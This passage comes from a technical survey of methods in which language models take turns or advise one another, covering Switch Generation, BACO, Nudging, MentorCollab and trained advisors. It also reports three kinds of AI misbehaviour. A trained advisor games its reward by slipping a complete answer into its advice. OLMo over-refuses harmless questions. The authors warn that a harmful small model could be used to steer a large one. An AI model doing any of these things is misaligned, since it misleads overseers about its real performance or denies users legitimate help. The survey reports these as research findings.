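| Solution with a wrong answer | 46.1 |
| Text from a different position | 44.3 |
| Verified solution with its tokens shuffled | 43.2 |
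| No reranker (small model alone) | 37.3 |

The steady decline indicates that the reranker learns something from the content and order of a correct solution. Yet even the reranker trained on shuffled tokens scored 5.9 points above the small model alone, which is 45% of the full gain. Shuffled text still contains the right numbers and symbols, which may carry some information. Any reasonable token from a larger pool may also help at these uncertain positions, for example by breaking a repetitive pattern. A reranker that chose among the same candidates at random would show how much of the gain comes from this effect alone.

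## Longer turns: switching between pretrained and aligned versions of a model

A single token from a larger model helps only if the small model can build on it. Longer turns partly avoid this problem, because the model that begins a step can also finish it. They also require fewer choices. For a 512-token answer, choosing a model for every token takes 512 choices, while choosing every 50 tokens takes at most 11, which makes a much larger router practical. Each choice also affects the final answer more, so it is easier to measure whether the choice was good.

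Longer segments make switching less precise. The whole Opdualag sentence would fit into one 50-token segment, so a single model would have to write both the drug names and the words around them. A model that makes an error at a random point in a 50-token segment also writes about 25 more tokens before another model can take over, compared with about 5 in a 10-token segment. Those 25 tokens may include several conclusions drawn from the error.

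### What pretrained models are still good at

Much of the work on longer turns combines models from different stages of the same training process. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, then train it further on human preferences or other rewards. The resulting aligned model follows instructions much better, but its answers are less varied. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained and aligned versions of Llama-3-8B by generating ten replies from each to every prompt in an open-ended set. On average, the pretrained version gave 8.1 different replies and the aligned version 2.6. However, the pretrained version's replies scored 1.3 for quality, as rated by another model, while the aligned version's scored 7.6.

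The training objectives explain much of this difference. Suppose that a certain question is followed by answer A in 70% of the training text and by answer B in 30%. If a pretrained model gives A the probability $p$, its average loss is

$$-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log (1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = 0.7$. Pretraining therefore favours probabilities that match real frequencies. Sampling from them gives varied answers, and they are a useful guide to how likely an answer is to be right, a property called calibration. Preference training instead favours whichever answer earns the highest reward. If people like A slightly more than B, the model earns most by always writing A, although developers usually limit how far it can move from the pretrained model. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, finds that alignment concentrates probability sharply from the start of an answer.

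### How Switch Generation chooses a model

*Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Switch Generation, in which a pretrained, a fine-tuned and an aligned model take turns writing segments of 50 tokens. The router is another language model, called the switcher. Its prompt contains the question, the answer so far with marks showing which model wrote each segment, and a request for the number of the model that should write next. The program turns the switcher's logits for the numbers 0, 1 and 2 into probabilities for the three models and draws one by top-p sampling. The aligned model always writes the first and last segments.

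The training labels come from trying out each candidate:

1. Randomly chosen models write a partial answer, one segment at a time. It stops at a random point between 10% and 90% of the maximum length.
2. Each candidate adds one segment to the same partial answer.
3. The program generates 32 continuations of each resulting text, again choosing a model at random for every segment.
4. It scores the finished answers with the task's own measure, such as accuracy. The candidate with the best average becomes the label.

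Unlike R2R, the method needs no judge to decide whether two segments are equivalent, because it measures their effect on the finished answer. Measuring that effect takes a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues used 10,000 labelled examples per task, which required 960,000 continuations with three candidates.

In this invented example, only one segment remains after the candidate's own. The figures show the percentage of answers that are correct when each model writes that last segment. For simplicity, any of the three models may write it.

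| Candidate | Pretrained finishes | Fine-tuned finishes | Aligned finishes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Fine-tuned | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Aligned | 10 | 20 | 90 | 40 |

With 32 continuations each, the candidates would lead to about 10, 19 and 13 correct answers, so the label is "fine-tuned". But this assumes that the program keeps choosing models at random, which the trained switcher does not do. The aligned model has begun a calculation that only it can finish, so a switcher that chose it twice in a row would be right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for one that followed the label.

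Following the labels is still better than switching at random, which would succeed 43% of the time here. In reinforcement learning, this step is called policy improvement, which means choosing the best next action on the assumption that the old strategy handles everything afterwards. If the averages are accurate, the new strategy is never worse than the old one. The usual next step is to repeat the process with the new strategy, which here would mean generating the continuations with the trained switcher, but Switch Generation stops after one round.

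The averages are also noisy. Even with the fine-tuned model's 20-point lead in the example, averaging over 32 continuations would wrongly rank the aligned model higher about one time in twenty. Many real differences are probably smaller, and the rule picks a model however small the difference is.

### Results with the Tulu 3 models

Feng and colleagues tested three stages of Tulu 3, a family of models built on Llama-3.1-8B, with a fourth 8-billion-parameter model as the switcher. The table shows results on six of the 18 datasets, with a separate switcher trained for each task. Higher scores are better.

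| Test | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Aligned | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing when not to answer (AbstainQA) | 62.9 | 49.4 | 44.4 | 74.2 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 10.4 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 39.2 |
| Varied reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard) | 38.1 | 26.7 | 35.2 | 58.3 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 27.2 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 59.6 |
| Writing poems | 24.6 | 49.5 | 77.7 | 70.3 |
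| Representing different viewpoints (Pluralism) | 32.2 | 58.9 | 50.9 | 53.2 |

Switching did better than every other method on 13 datasets. On four others, a single model did better: the aligned model at poems and general instructions, the fine-tuned model at representing different viewpoints, and the pretrained model at producing random numbers. The result for poems is surprising because Feng and colleagues had listed creativity among the skills a pretrained model should help with.

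On AbstainQA, the pretrained model was the best of the three models, and switching improved on its score by 20 of 178 questions. These scores may not reflect good calibration, because the measure also gives a model credit for declining a question that it would have got wrong. A weak model can therefore score well by declining often.

The average improvement over the other methods was 12.9%, but this figure is relative, so low scores inflate it. On GuessBench, a creative guessing game, switching scored 13.6% and the best other method scored 8.8%. That is a relative gain of 55%, but only 12 more correct answers out of 250.

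Some of the improvement may also come from formatting. None of the three models scored above 12% on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions that mostly have four or five options, so guessing would have scored higher. The scoring program probably couldn't find a choice in many of their answers. The labels depend on scores, so a switcher would learn to favour models that state an answer clearly.

### Segment length and random switching

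Further tests varied the segment length and the way of choosing a model:

| Method | TruthfulQA | Pluralism | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | PopQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 30.6 | 58.9 | 56.8 | 38.1 | 31.2 |
| Trained switcher, 100 tokens | 30.3 | 53.3 | 44.7 | 40.4 | 32.0 |
| Trained switcher, 50 tokens | 39.2 | 53.2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 37.7 |
| Trained switcher, 30 tokens | 35.8 | 55.7 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 33.8 |
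| Trained switcher, 20 tokens | 32.6 | 56.8 | 47.8 | 48.1 | 31.8 |
| Trained switcher, 10 tokens | 31.0 | 54.5 | 51.4 | 48.7 | 32.8 |
| Random switching | 27.1 | 54.8 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 27.9 |
| Untrained switcher | 31.1 | 53.1 | 47.9 | 41.8 | 32.1 |

Segments of 50 tokens did best on four of the five tests. This is weaker evidence for that length than it seems, because a switcher trained on 50-token segments should do best with them, and Feng and colleagues don't mention retraining it for the other lengths.

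Comparing the trained switcher with random switching shows how much the learned choice contributes. On GSM8K, random switching scored 12 points below the aligned model, so poor switching can hurt performance. But on BIG-Bench Hard it scored 15 points above the best single model, about three-quarters of the trained switcher's gain, so mixing the models seems to help there almost regardless of the order. The paper says that training the switcher helped on all five tests, but on Pluralism random switching did slightly better than the trained switcher.

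Feng and colleagues also argue that the switcher learns to use helpful sequences of models more often. The correlation is positive, but a sequence's frequency explains less than 2% of the variation in how much it helps. They found the aligned model more often at the beginning and end of answers, though the rule about the first and last segments partly guarantees this.

The switcher transfers to other models to some extent. A switcher trained on all 18 tasks could combine three versions of Qwen2.5-7B without further training. Together, they scored on average 5.8% higher on three tests, in relative terms, than the best single version. On BIG-Bench Hard, the score rose from 70.7% to 73.7%. The gain was 14.3% with only the pretrained and aligned Tulu models, and 3.1% with three models specialised in different subjects. This smaller gain fits the method's purpose, since Feng and colleagues note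 in *MoCo* that they designed it for pretrained and aligned models. The same switcher also worked on new tasks. On MATH, the Tulu models together scored 37.4%, compared with 28.7% for the aligned model alone.

A single model can give much of the benefit of switching. Feng and colleagues trained the aligned model on answers written by switching between versions, and on its own it kept 58% of the gain while using a quarter of the compute.

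### Switching by fixed rules

Wang, Yang and colleagues propose BACO, a method that switches between a pretrained and an aligned model without a trained router. It can switch after any complete word. Its basic rule measures the pretrained model's uncertainty by the probability of that model's most likely token. If this probability is below a threshold, the pretrained model writes the next token. Otherwise, the aligned model does.

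This is the opposite of the usual approach to deferral. Nudging, for instance, has an aligned model write where a pretrained model is uncertain, whereas BACO leaves those positions to the pretrained model because uncertainty suggests that many continuations would be acceptable. Suppose the request is "Suggest a summer trip destination in the US" and the threshold is 0.3. After "You could visit", the pretrained model may give its top token a probability of only 0.08, which is below the threshold, so it chooses the destination. If it writes "Yellowstone" and then gives "National" a probability of 0.9, the aligned model writes the next word. A higher threshold gives the pretrained model more of the text, so a user can trade quality for variety by changing one setting.

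Other rules choose the model by entropy or by the kind of word. One assigns punctuation and formatting to the aligned model, and another assigns it function words such as "and" or "if". The best version checks for punctuation first, then applies the uncertainty rule. The aligned model also writes the first token, and the answer can end only where the aligned model's most likely next token is the end token.

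Wang and colleagues compared methods by varying each one's main setting and plotting quality against diversity. The scores below are areas under these curves on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many good answers. They range from 0 to 1 and are averages over many pairs of measures. The last column leaves out diversity measures that only compare wording.

| Method | All measures | Diversity of meaning |
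|---|---|---|
| Aligned model at different temperatures | 0.200 | 0.128 |
| Nudging | 0.176 | 0.161 |
| BACO, uncertainty rule | 0.415 | 0.397 |
| BACO, random switching | 0.451 | 0.409 |
| BACO, punctuation and uncertainty rules | 0.474 | 0.452 |
| Two aligned models, same rules | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The last row is strong evidence that the pretrained model matters, since switching between two aligned models achieved almost nothing. The evidence for the switching rules is weaker, because random switching beat the uncertainty rule on both averages and came close to the best combination. Wang and colleagues also tested a blend of the two models, which never gave the best trade-off, though one might expect averaging to work nearly as well as random switching because the two are so similar.

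BACO's advantage also depends on which models are used. With OLMo 2, Nudging had a larger area than BACO (0.281 against 0.236), although BACO more often gave the best trade-off at a given level of quality.

Four student raters compared BACO with the aligned model on 20 prompts from each of two datasets, with settings chosen so that the two had similar automatic quality scores. The raters judged BACO's replies more varied in 79% of comparisons on NoveltyBench and in 64% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They also rated the quality of BACO's replies higher on both datasets. The sample is small, and the raters often disagreed about diversity.

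When the threshold strongly favours the pretrained model, answers sometimes end too soon. Asked for a joke, the system once wrote only "Here's one for ya." This probably happened because one model had written an opening that the other could not continue well.

### Checking a segment before accepting it

A system can limit the damage from a bad segment by checking it before adding it to the text, as *MentorCollab* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does. A small model writes the answer and consults a larger reasoning model at a random 25% of positions. If the two models would write the same next word, the small model continues. Otherwise, each writes 16 tokens, and a verifier picks one of the two segments. The verifier is either a small trained network or the small model itself, which chooses between options A and B with no indication of which model wrote each.

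Looking ahead lets the verifier compare two developed steps instead of two single words, but it also makes the program discard one segment after every disagreement. Checking at random positions is simple but wasteful, and often misses the start of an error. On average, the larger model supplied 18.4% of the final text.

Wang and colleagues found that longer segments didn't consistently improve MentorCollab's accuracy, and that 4 to 8 tokens were often enough. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Switch Generation results, because in MentorCollab the small model writes by default and a short segment only has to correct its course.

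The verifier helped Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the small models at maths. Without the verifier, accuracy fell sharply when the larger model intervened often. For weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B, the verifier sometimes rejected segments that would have helped.

Across five small models and three subject areas, accuracy rose in 12 of 15 combinations, by 3.0 points on average. But the main tests stopped every answer at 512 tokens, which is far too short for reasoning models. The table shows how the limit affects results on MATH, with Qwen3-8B as the small model and Qwen3-14B as the large one.

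| Maximum tokens | Small model alone (%) | Large model alone (%) | Nudging (%) | MentorCollab (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 43.6 | 1.8 | 26.4 | 46.6 |
| 1,024 | 44.8 | 22.8 | 44.0 | 48.4 |
| 2,048 | 44.2 | 45.0 | 56.2 | 45.4 |

With a limit of 512 tokens, the large model almost never reached an answer. At 2,048 tokens, it slightly outscored the small model, and Nudging did much better than MentorCollab. When MentorCollab paired the smaller Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B, it still led at 2,048 tokens, scoring 51.4% compared with 49.4% for Qwen3-32B alone. But even 2,048 tokens is a tight limit for such models, and the large model's scores were still rising steeply. MentorCollab is therefore most promising when answers have to be short, and the large model might well do better alone without a limit.

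## A small model that guides a larger one

A small aligned model can guide a much larger pretrained one because the two can complement each other. This is a form of scaffolding, in which one model supplies the structure, style or plan of an answer and another supplies the content.

In scaffolding, the model that controls which one writes next isn't necessarily the one with more knowledge. In Co-LLM, the small model controls the turns, although the large one usually has more knowledge. In Nudging, the large pretrained model has more knowledge and in effect also controls the turns, because its uncertainty triggers each handover, but the small model still sets the style. The models can also contribute different kinds of knowledge to one answer. Llemma-34B had learned more mathematics, while the tuned Llama-7B had learned how to present the result.

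### Templates and formulas in Co-LLM's answers

Shen and colleagues noticed two patterns in Co-LLM's finished answers, although its training doesn't prescribe any division of labour. When a user asked about extinct bears, Llama-7B wrote the template of a list and deferred to Llama-70B for each item. In a mathematics problem, Llama-7B wrote most of the solution and used Llemma-34B for parts of a formula, much as a program calls a calculator through an API.

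The direct evidence for these patterns is a handful of printed examples. Shen and colleagues don't count how often the assistant writes names, numbers, punctuation or connecting words. They would have to compare such a count with how common each kind of token is. If names and numbers make up a third of the text, they would also make up a third of the deferrals if the models switched at random.

The deferral rates give indirect evidence of whether the small model writes a template for the larger one to fill in. Llama-70B wrote about 10% of the tokens on AlpacaEval and 20% on the biomedical questions, so the small model could have written a template there. But on MATH, the assistants wrote between 60% and 90% of the tokens in all four pairs of models that Shen and colleagues tested. An assistant that writes so much must also be supplying most of the structure. Shen and colleagues have a separate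 term for this, the "leading" style.

Other studies suggest a different division of labour, in which the large model often sets the direction and the small one carries on. *Fast and Slow Generating* found that the large model needed to step in for roughly a fifth of the tokens, more often when the gap in size was larger, and that its help mattered most at the beginning of an answer. R2R's calls to the large model likewise cluster where a new thought begins. The finding that a minority of tokens matter most therefore seems fairly general, but the pattern of the small model writing a template for the large one to fill in does not.

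### Nudging a large pretrained model

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, build the division of labour into the method. A large pretrained model writes the answer, and a small aligned model adds a word wherever the large one is uncertain. The rule needs no training:

$$z_t = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (small aligned model)} & \text{if } \max_v P_{\text{large}}(v \mid x_{<t}) < \gamma \\ 0 \text{ (large pretrained model)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

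The threshold $\gamma$ was 0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for the other model families in the main tests.

In one example, the models must work out how many students missed the cut if 39 girls and 4 boys tried out for a basketball team and 26 got called back. Llama-2-70B alone immediately gives the wrong answer, 21. With nudging, a small chat model opens with "Sure, I'd", and the large model continues. The small model later adds "So, let's", which leads the large model to work through the problem step by step and reach the correct answer, 17.

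The method relies on two observations. First, Fei and colleagues found that a pretrained model is usually uncertain at positions where its aligned version's top token is not among the pretrained model's top three. A threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of these positions while selecting only 11% of all positions. Second, a small aligned model often makes a similar choice to a large one at these positions. The large model's top token was among the small one's top three in 58–88% of cases for Llama 2 and Gemma 2, but in only 38–47% for OLMo.

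The small model supplies a whole word because the large model may turn a single token into a different word. When the small Llama model wrote "Sure", the large one tended to complete it as "Surely", which usually led to worse answers. The small model also decides when to stop. At each handover it drafts up to 16 tokens, and if the draft reaches the end of the answer, the program keeps all of it. In mathematics, the small model may therefore write the last number in the response, on which the score depends.

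The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge. "With examples" means that the large pretrained model worked alone, with three sample exchanges in its prompt.

| Family (large, small) | Large pretrained | With examples | Small aligned | Nudging | Large aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 46.6 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
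| Gemma 2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 16.2 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Nudging outperformed both of the models it combines in every family, although the small model usually wrote only about a tenth of the tokens. The comparison with the large pretrained model exaggerates the benefit. Without examples, Gemma-2-27B often produced output such as an endless list of empty steps, so its 12.4% mostly reflects a failure to answer in the right form. Adding three examples to the prompt recovered about four-fifths of the gain from nudging for Gemma 2 and half for Llama 2. The examples backfired with OLMo, which then refused many harmless questions.

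The narrow leads over the large aligned models each depend on a single benchmark. For Llama 2, it is a puzzle about whether a coin ends up heads, where the aligned model tends to reply that the chance is 50%. Without that puzzle, Llama-2-70B-chat leads by 58.6 to 57.9. For OLMo, it is a set of arithmetic problems, and without them the aligned model leads by 39.8 to 37.8. Even so, a much smaller aligned model can provide most of the benefit of aligning the large one, which is impressive.

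Some evidence suggests that the small model supplies form rather than content. Fei and colleagues print many answers in which its words are mostly greetings, list numbers and transitions, but these are again only examples. An experiment with Gemma 2 gives better evidence. Replacing the small aligned model with a larger one hardly helped on three benchmarks, while using a larger pretrained model helped a lot. If the aligned model had been contributing knowledge, its size should have mattered more.

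The two models can also come from different families. Guidance from Llama-2-7B-chat raised Gemma-2-27B's score on GSM8K to 65.3%, compared with 48.5% for Llama-2-70B-chat. But the aligned Gemma-2-2B scored 63.8% on its own, so most of that advantage comes from the newer model family.

### Where nudging breaks down

Nudging works best when alignment has mainly taught a model how to present what it already knows. Llama 3's developers also used alignment to improve mathematics, coding and reasoning, and with these models the pair often did worse than the small model alone. On GSM8K, the pretrained Llama-3-70B scored 39.7%, the aligned 8B model 73.3%, and the two together 68.5%. Developers have since put even more effort into training reasoning after pretraining, so the failure with Llama 3 is probably more relevant to current models than the successes with Llama 2.

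A forced word can also spoil a reasonable attempt. When Gemma-2-27B was asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y, its attempt without nudging included "young, youthful, and yippee". With nudging, it answered "You are a helpful assistant." Low confidence doesn't always mean that the small model's word will be better.

Feng and colleagues tested their own version of Nudging for *MoCo*. With three specialised models, it averaged 0.550, compared with 0.549 for the best single model. With three general-purpose models, it averaged 0.625, compared with 0.582. The general-purpose models all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so we can learn little from that result about a small model guiding a much larger one.

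On requests that test safety, GPT-4o rated nudged answers much safer than answers from the pretrained models alone. But Fei and colleagues warn that someone could also use a small model trained on harmful material to steer a large pretrained model toward harmful answers.

### Written advice for a closed model

Nudging needs the large model's token probabilities and a way to put words into its reply, and developers of closed models often provide neither. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small open model, the advisor, to write advice for each input. This advice goes into the prompt of a larger closed model, which writes the whole answer.

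Advice and nudging both work by changing the prefix, the text (including the prompt) on which the large model's predictions depend. Neither changes the model's weights or adjusts its probabilities directly. A nudging word stays in the answer and the large model has to continue from it, whereas advice remains outside the answer and can be ignored. Advice is therefore not turn-taking in the strict sense, and its deferral rate is zero.

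Training works as follows:

1. The advisor reads an input, such as a person's tax details, and writes several alternative pieces of advice.
2. The closed model answers once with each piece in its prompt.
3. The program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if the tax calculation is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Reinforcement learning makes advice with an above-average reward more likely, and other advice less likely.

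The size of the adjustment depends on how each reward $R_i$ compares with the others for the same input:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average reward and $s_R$ the standard deviation. If two out of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The two successful pieces of advice get an adjustment of about +1.7, and the other six get about −0.6. If all eight answers fail, every adjustment is zero and the advisor learns nothing. For a software task, Asawa and colleagues therefore removed training problems that the closed model had not solved in five attempts.

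Training the advisor requires only text from the closed model, but going through 200 inputs 20 times, with eight pieces of advice per input each time, takes 32,000 calls. Asawa and colleagues estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained with cheaper models and then paired the finished advisor with a stronger one. For each task below, they used the first model listed for training.

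| Task | Closed model | Alone | With trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations (% correct) | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 76.8 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Translation from Kalamang (similarity to reference) | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Software repairs (average steps, fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |

The advisors transferred to every stronger model, and the software advisor did so without reducing the share of problems solved. Some also worked across companies. The Kalamang advisor, for instance, raised Claude 4.5 Haiku from 40.2 to 45.1. (The paper's abstract credits Gemini 3 Pro with 24.6% fewer steps, but that is the saving for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro give 17%.)

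These tests are narrow. The tax test has 25 questions from the easiest level, so GPT-5.2's gain of 18 points is fewer than five questions. The software problems all come from one Python library, and the advisor may have learned patterns specific to it. For Kalamang, a language with very little written material, the gain nearly vanished with GPT-5, which was already close to the human score of 51.6.

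### When the advice contains the answer

An advisor can write anything that raises the reward, including the answer itself. In one test, the system had to write reviews for five named users, each with a preferred length that the prompt didn't mention. A review that matched the preferred length exactly earned a reward of 1, and one that differed from it by 100% earned 0.5. After training, the advisor recommended 8 to 10 words for a user who liked ten-word book reviews, and it included a complete review of *Frankenstein* as an example, which the closed model could copy.

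Something similar may explain part of the gain on Kalamang. When Asawa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate directly, it scored 42.4, close to the 45.8 of GPT-4o mini with an advisor and well above GPT-4o mini alone. When they instead gave Qwen2.5-7B a trained 3-billion-parameter advisor, it scored 39.0. Training a small model on the task itself is thus a strong alternative to training an advisor, but the main comparisons leave it out.

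Advisors learned hidden preferences well, with an average reward of 0.94 for review length, and did better than a prompt that listed every user's preference. With 100 users, the advisor's average fell to 0.85, compared with 0.63 for the full list. A more practical baseline would look up the current user's preference and insert only that.

Bad advice can make the closed model perform worse. Before training, the tax advisor reduced GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. An untrained advisor also made Gemini 2.5 Flash faster at software repairs but lowered its success rate from 61.2% to 52.6%. For the tax task, Asawa and colleagues had the closed model write a first attempt before the advisor commented on it. This makes the advisor's task easier but doubles the number of calls to the closed model.

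Advice did not always help. An advisor trained for MATH-500 did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results, presumably because the 7-billion-parameter advisor had no useful mathematics to add. Asawa and colleagues also let the closed models choose when to request advice, but the models rarely requested it. The opposite arrangement, in which the model doing the task consults a stronger advisor, is a form of tool use.

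### Learning which advice changes the outcome

A single reward for a long task doesn't show which piece of advice helped. In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. Advice to look up the number would fix an error, while more detailed advice about the search may be sensible but wouldn't change anything. Such advice is like the harmless token differences that R2R tries to ignore.

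In their method, a separate model reviews imperfect attempts and proposes corrections to the advice. The program then selects the decisions worth learning from. For a recorded response $y$ of $T$ tokens by the large model, it calculates

$$c = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \log P_{\text{adv}}(y_t \mid \text{with advice}, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{adv}}(y_t \mid \text{without}, y_{<t}) \right]$$

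Both probabilities come from the advisor, since the closed model doesn't reveal its own. If the advice doubles the probability of every token, $c$ is about 0.69. If it makes no difference, $c$ is zero and the program usually ignores the correction. The program sets the cutoff at the 95th percentile of the scores for advice taken from unrelated tasks. The score is only a proxy for the advice's effect on the closed model, because it measures how the advice changes the advisor's prediction of the response.

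Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to advise two much newer closed models. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly on BFCL-v3, a test of calling software tools over several turns of conversation.

| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| A second copy of the closed model | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on rewards alone | 61.4 | 58.9 |
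| Rewards and randomly selected corrections | 62.9 | 60.6 |
| Rewards and corrections selected by $c$ | 67.8 | 63.1 |

This is better evidence for trained advice than the earlier tests because it covers 320 tasks and three training runs. Training on rewards alone, which follows Asawa and colleagues' approach, added about four points. Random selection used as many corrections per attempt as selection by score would have kept, so the further gain comes from choosing the right ones. But for Claude, an untrained second copy of the same model provided about two-thirds of the total gain.

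With Gemini, the advisor helped most on tasks with a lot of text to read, where accuracy rose from 57.1% to 71.7%. It also added more than 11 points when a necessary tool or piece of information was missing. On ordinary tasks, accuracy rose only from 70.8% to 73.3%. The advisor could produce this pattern by reminding the model of earlier details and of what is still missing, which is closer to supporting the model's own work than to supplying an answer. Without retraining, the advisors also raised the average score on four other benchmarks by 2.7 points for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude. When Agrawal and colleagues swapped the advisors between Gemini and Claude, the advisors still did better than swapped advisors trained on rewards alone, but not as well as an advisor trained for the model it was advising.

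Three more papers on training advisors appeared in October 2026, including *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026). In *RLPE* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter advisor examines ten records of a model's behaviour before writing a prompt for that model. Its prompts improved the performance of models far larger than those used in training. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) trains advisors of 4 and 8 billion parameters on other models' failures. On BIRD, a set of database questions, advice from the versions saved after the fourth, fifth and sixth passes through the training data added 1.1, 3.5 and 2.8 points. The researchers kept the fifth-pass version because it scored best on these validation questions, so 3.5 points probably overstates its benefit on new ones.

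## One model calling another as a tool

Closed models rarely requested advice in Asawa and colleagues' tests, so a model that decides for itself when to get help seems to need training, or at least instructions, on when to ask. One way to provide this is to treat the assistant as a tool that the model calls.

To call the assistant, the controller writes a command as part of its ordinary output. The program recognises the command, pauses the controller and sends a request to the assistant. The program then adds the assistant's text to the prefix, and the controller continues from there. In the Opdualag sentence, Llama could write "Opdualag contains" followed by a command requesting four tokens, and Meditron would supply "n", "iv", "ol" and "umab".

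In Co-LLM, by contrast, the deferral probability is hidden and the decision doesn't appear in the text. A command begins with a marker, which is chosen from the same probability distribution as every word in the vocabulary. Suppose the marker has a probability of 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the controller makes the call if the other 0.7 is spread over many words, but not if a single word has 0.4. Uncertainty about the next word therefore makes a call more likely, even without an explicit rule.

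A command can carry details, such as a question or the number of tokens needed. It can also stay in the controller's prefix, so earlier calls influence later decisions. But each command takes several tokens to write, which is a lot if the assistant returns only one. The method also has no deferral threshold to adjust after training.

### Toolformer: choosing the positions before training

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught GPT-J, a pretrained 6.7-billion-parameter model, to call five tools. Two of the tools were language models: Atlas, which answers factual questions, and a 600-million-parameter translation model. The others were a calculator, a calendar and a Wikipedia search engine.

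The training data started as ordinary web text, to which the researchers added calls:

1. With a few example calls in its prompt, GPT-J processes a text and estimates at each position how likely a call is to begin there. The program keeps the likeliest positions, and GPT-J writes several possible calls for each.
2. The program carries out these calls and records the results.
3. It keeps a call only if the result makes the next few tokens of the text easier to predict.
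4. GPT-J trains on the text with the remaining calls inserted.

The test in the third step uses a weighted loss. For a call at position $i$, with $u$ standing for any extra text placed before the passage, the loss is

$$L(u) = -\sum_{j \ge i} w_{j-i} \log P(x_j \mid u, x_{<j})$$

The weights $w$ add up to 1 and fall to zero after five tokens, so a result must be useful almost immediately. The program computes the loss with the call and its result, with the call but no result, and with neither. It keeps the call if the first loss is lower than both of the others by at least a set amount.

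In one text, a call to the question-answering model follows the words "The Nile has an approximate length of" and returns "6,853 km". The loss falls by 2.08, so the next tokens become about eight times as likely on (geometric) average. In another text, the calculator divides 85 by 23, although the 23 is a percentage. The loss rises by 0.02, so the program discards the call.

When the trained GPT-J writes an answer, the program pauses it at an arrow that marks the end of a request, inserts the tool's result and lets it continue. On T-REx, a set of statements that are each missing a fact, its accuracy was 53.5% with tool calls and 34.9% with calls switched off. GPT-3, which is about 25 times as large, scored 39.8%. The comparison doesn't include a score for Atlas on its own, which matters because the trained GPT-J called Atlas for nearly every statement.

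That high rate was partly the researchers' choice. Under greedy decoding, the model made a call for only 40.3% of T-REx statements and 8.5% of questions in another set, WebQS. Schick and colleagues therefore started a call whenever the marker was among the ten most likely tokens, and allowed at most one call per question. Calls under greedy decoding were somewhat selective. The model correctly completed 44.3% of the T-REx statements for which it made no call, well above its 34.9% average across all statements without calls. The top-ten rule produced higher overall scores but lost this selectivity.

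Toolformer does not account for how much computation a call takes. Its labels also reflect GPT-J as it was before it was fine-tuned on them, a weakness shared by the fixed labels that Shen and colleagues tested against Co-LLM.

### RelayLLM: requesting a number of tokens

*RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains the controller on the results of its own calls. The controller is a small Qwen3 model and the assistant is Qwen3-8B. To request the next $n$ tokens of the answer, the controller writes a command made up of an opening marker, the number $n$ and a closing marker. The assistant receives the question and the answer so far, with the commands removed because its training included no such commands. It writes $n$ tokens, or fewer if it reaches the end of the answer. The controller then resumes writing with the full text in its prefix, including its own commands.

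An untrained controller would almost never write a valid command, so training begins with a warm-up. The controller answers questions by itself, the program inserts commands at random positions in these answers, and the controller trains on the result. Each command requests between 1 and 9,000 tokens, capped at the length of the remaining answer. Because the positions are random, this stage can teach only the command format, not where help is useful. Training on the controller's own answers changes its writing as little as possible, but it also means that the controller wrote the text after each command, whereas in use the assistant would write it.

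The controller then learns the timing and length of its calls through reinforcement learning. For each question, it produces a group of eight attempts, and the assistant answers any calls. The reward for an attempt depends on how the whole group did. In this table, $\rho$ is the deferral rate.

| Result of the group | Correct, no call | Correct, with call | Wrong, no call | Wrong, with call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
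| At least one attempt succeeds alone | 1.5 | $1-\rho$ | 0 | 0 |
| Only attempts with calls succeed | – | $1-\rho$ | −1 | not given |
| Every attempt fails | – | – | 0 | $\rho$ |

The program converts rewards into adjustments using the same formula as for the trained advisors. The next table shows a group of four attempts under each of the three results. Each cell gives the outcome, the reward and, in brackets, the adjustment. In the middle column, the 0 for a wrong answer with a call is an assumption.

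| Share from assistant | One succeeds alone | One succeeds, with a call | All fail |
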